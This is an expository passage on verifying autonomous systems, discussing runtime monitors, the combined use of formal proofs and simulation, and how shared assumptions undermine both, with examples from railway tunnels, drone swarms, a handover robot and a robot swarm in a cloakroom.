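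Proofs and simulations both rest on assumptions that can become false, so the designer should monitor those assumptions while the system runs. At the tunnel, a counter could compare the number of axles that enter with the number that leave. Another monitor could raise an alarm when a crossing takes longer than five minutes, the longest time the simulations covered. Such an alarm means an estimate or a proof may no longer apply, even if no train is in danger yet. The designer also has to decide in advance what happens after an alarm, for instance that both lights turn red and a dispatcher takes over.

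Communication delays, for example, are worth monitoring. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) put a collision check on board eight drones. Each drone calculates a box that contains every position it could reach in the next four seconds, broadcasts it and compares it with the boxes it receives. If two boxes overlap, the drones take avoiding action. The check worked in outdoor flights, including six with all eight drones, and no drones collided. But it took about half a second, of which broadcasting took 300 to 500 milliseconds. A simulation with instant messages would have left out most of that delay. If a box arrives too late, the receiving drone has to discard it, and the check no longer covers the drone that sent it.

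The same monitor can sometimes be used in both simulation and operation. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that reads only a standard record of events and sits between an agent's planner and the software that carries out its plans. In one experiment, a language model replaced a scripted planner, and the monitor's rules stayed the same. Reusing the monitor removes one source of error, since nobody has to translate the rules again for the live system.

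### Two models to maintain and one assumption to share

Using both methods means building two models and updating both whenever the design changes. If someone changes the controller's rule in the simulation but forgets the formal model, the proof no longer applies to the railway being simulated. Webster and colleagues completed all these rounds of comparison for only one property, the success rate. They checked seven other requirements where they could but did not resolve the disagreements. In a small survey, *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), 24 per cent of 37 respondents had used simulation to check their models, and only 10 per cent had used automated analysis.

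Every requirement also has two versions. BERT 2 was supposed to hand over the object whenever the person was ready. It did so in all 446 simulated cases, but in only 90 per cent of the cases with volunteers. The simulator's check counted a person as ready only if the sensors reported it, so a sensor error could never count as a failure.

Agreement between proof and simulation can be more dangerous than disagreement, because it gives nobody a reason to look further. Suppose each method misses 10 per cent of serious faults. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent of these faults escape both. If they miss the same faults because they share an assumption, 10 per cent still escape both, even though the designer has two favourable results.

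Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, studied five robots that carry items in a cloakroom and must never enter the area in front of a fire exit. Robots entered that area in two simulators, in the formal model and in the real room. But they had built the formal model from data recorded in the simulations, so it would reproduce the simulators' mistakes. If the simulated robots had stayed out of the area, the formal model would probably have shown no fault either. The independent evidence came from the real room, where a robot was in the forbidden area for an average of 73 of the 200 seconds, compared with 46 in the more realistic simulator.

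One of BERT 2's rules seems to have suffered from this problem. The robot must not let go of a table leg if the person is not ready. PRISM calculated a 100 per cent probability that the robot would obey, and the simulated robot did so in all 53 relevant runs. But the formal model assumed that the sensors never wrongly report a person as ready, and the simulator's check relied on the sensors too. The volunteers were ready every time, so the experiment also could not show whether a false reading could make the robot drop the leg.

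Two teams that work separately from the same requirements are less likely to make the same mistakes. Webster and colleagues cite a project that built its simulator and its formal model independently for this reason. A language model could now write both quickly, but if it misread the requirements, the same error could end up in both. Separate teams can also share a false belief, for instance that trains never lose contact in tunnels. Someone has to compare the models with records from real tunnels to discover such an error.
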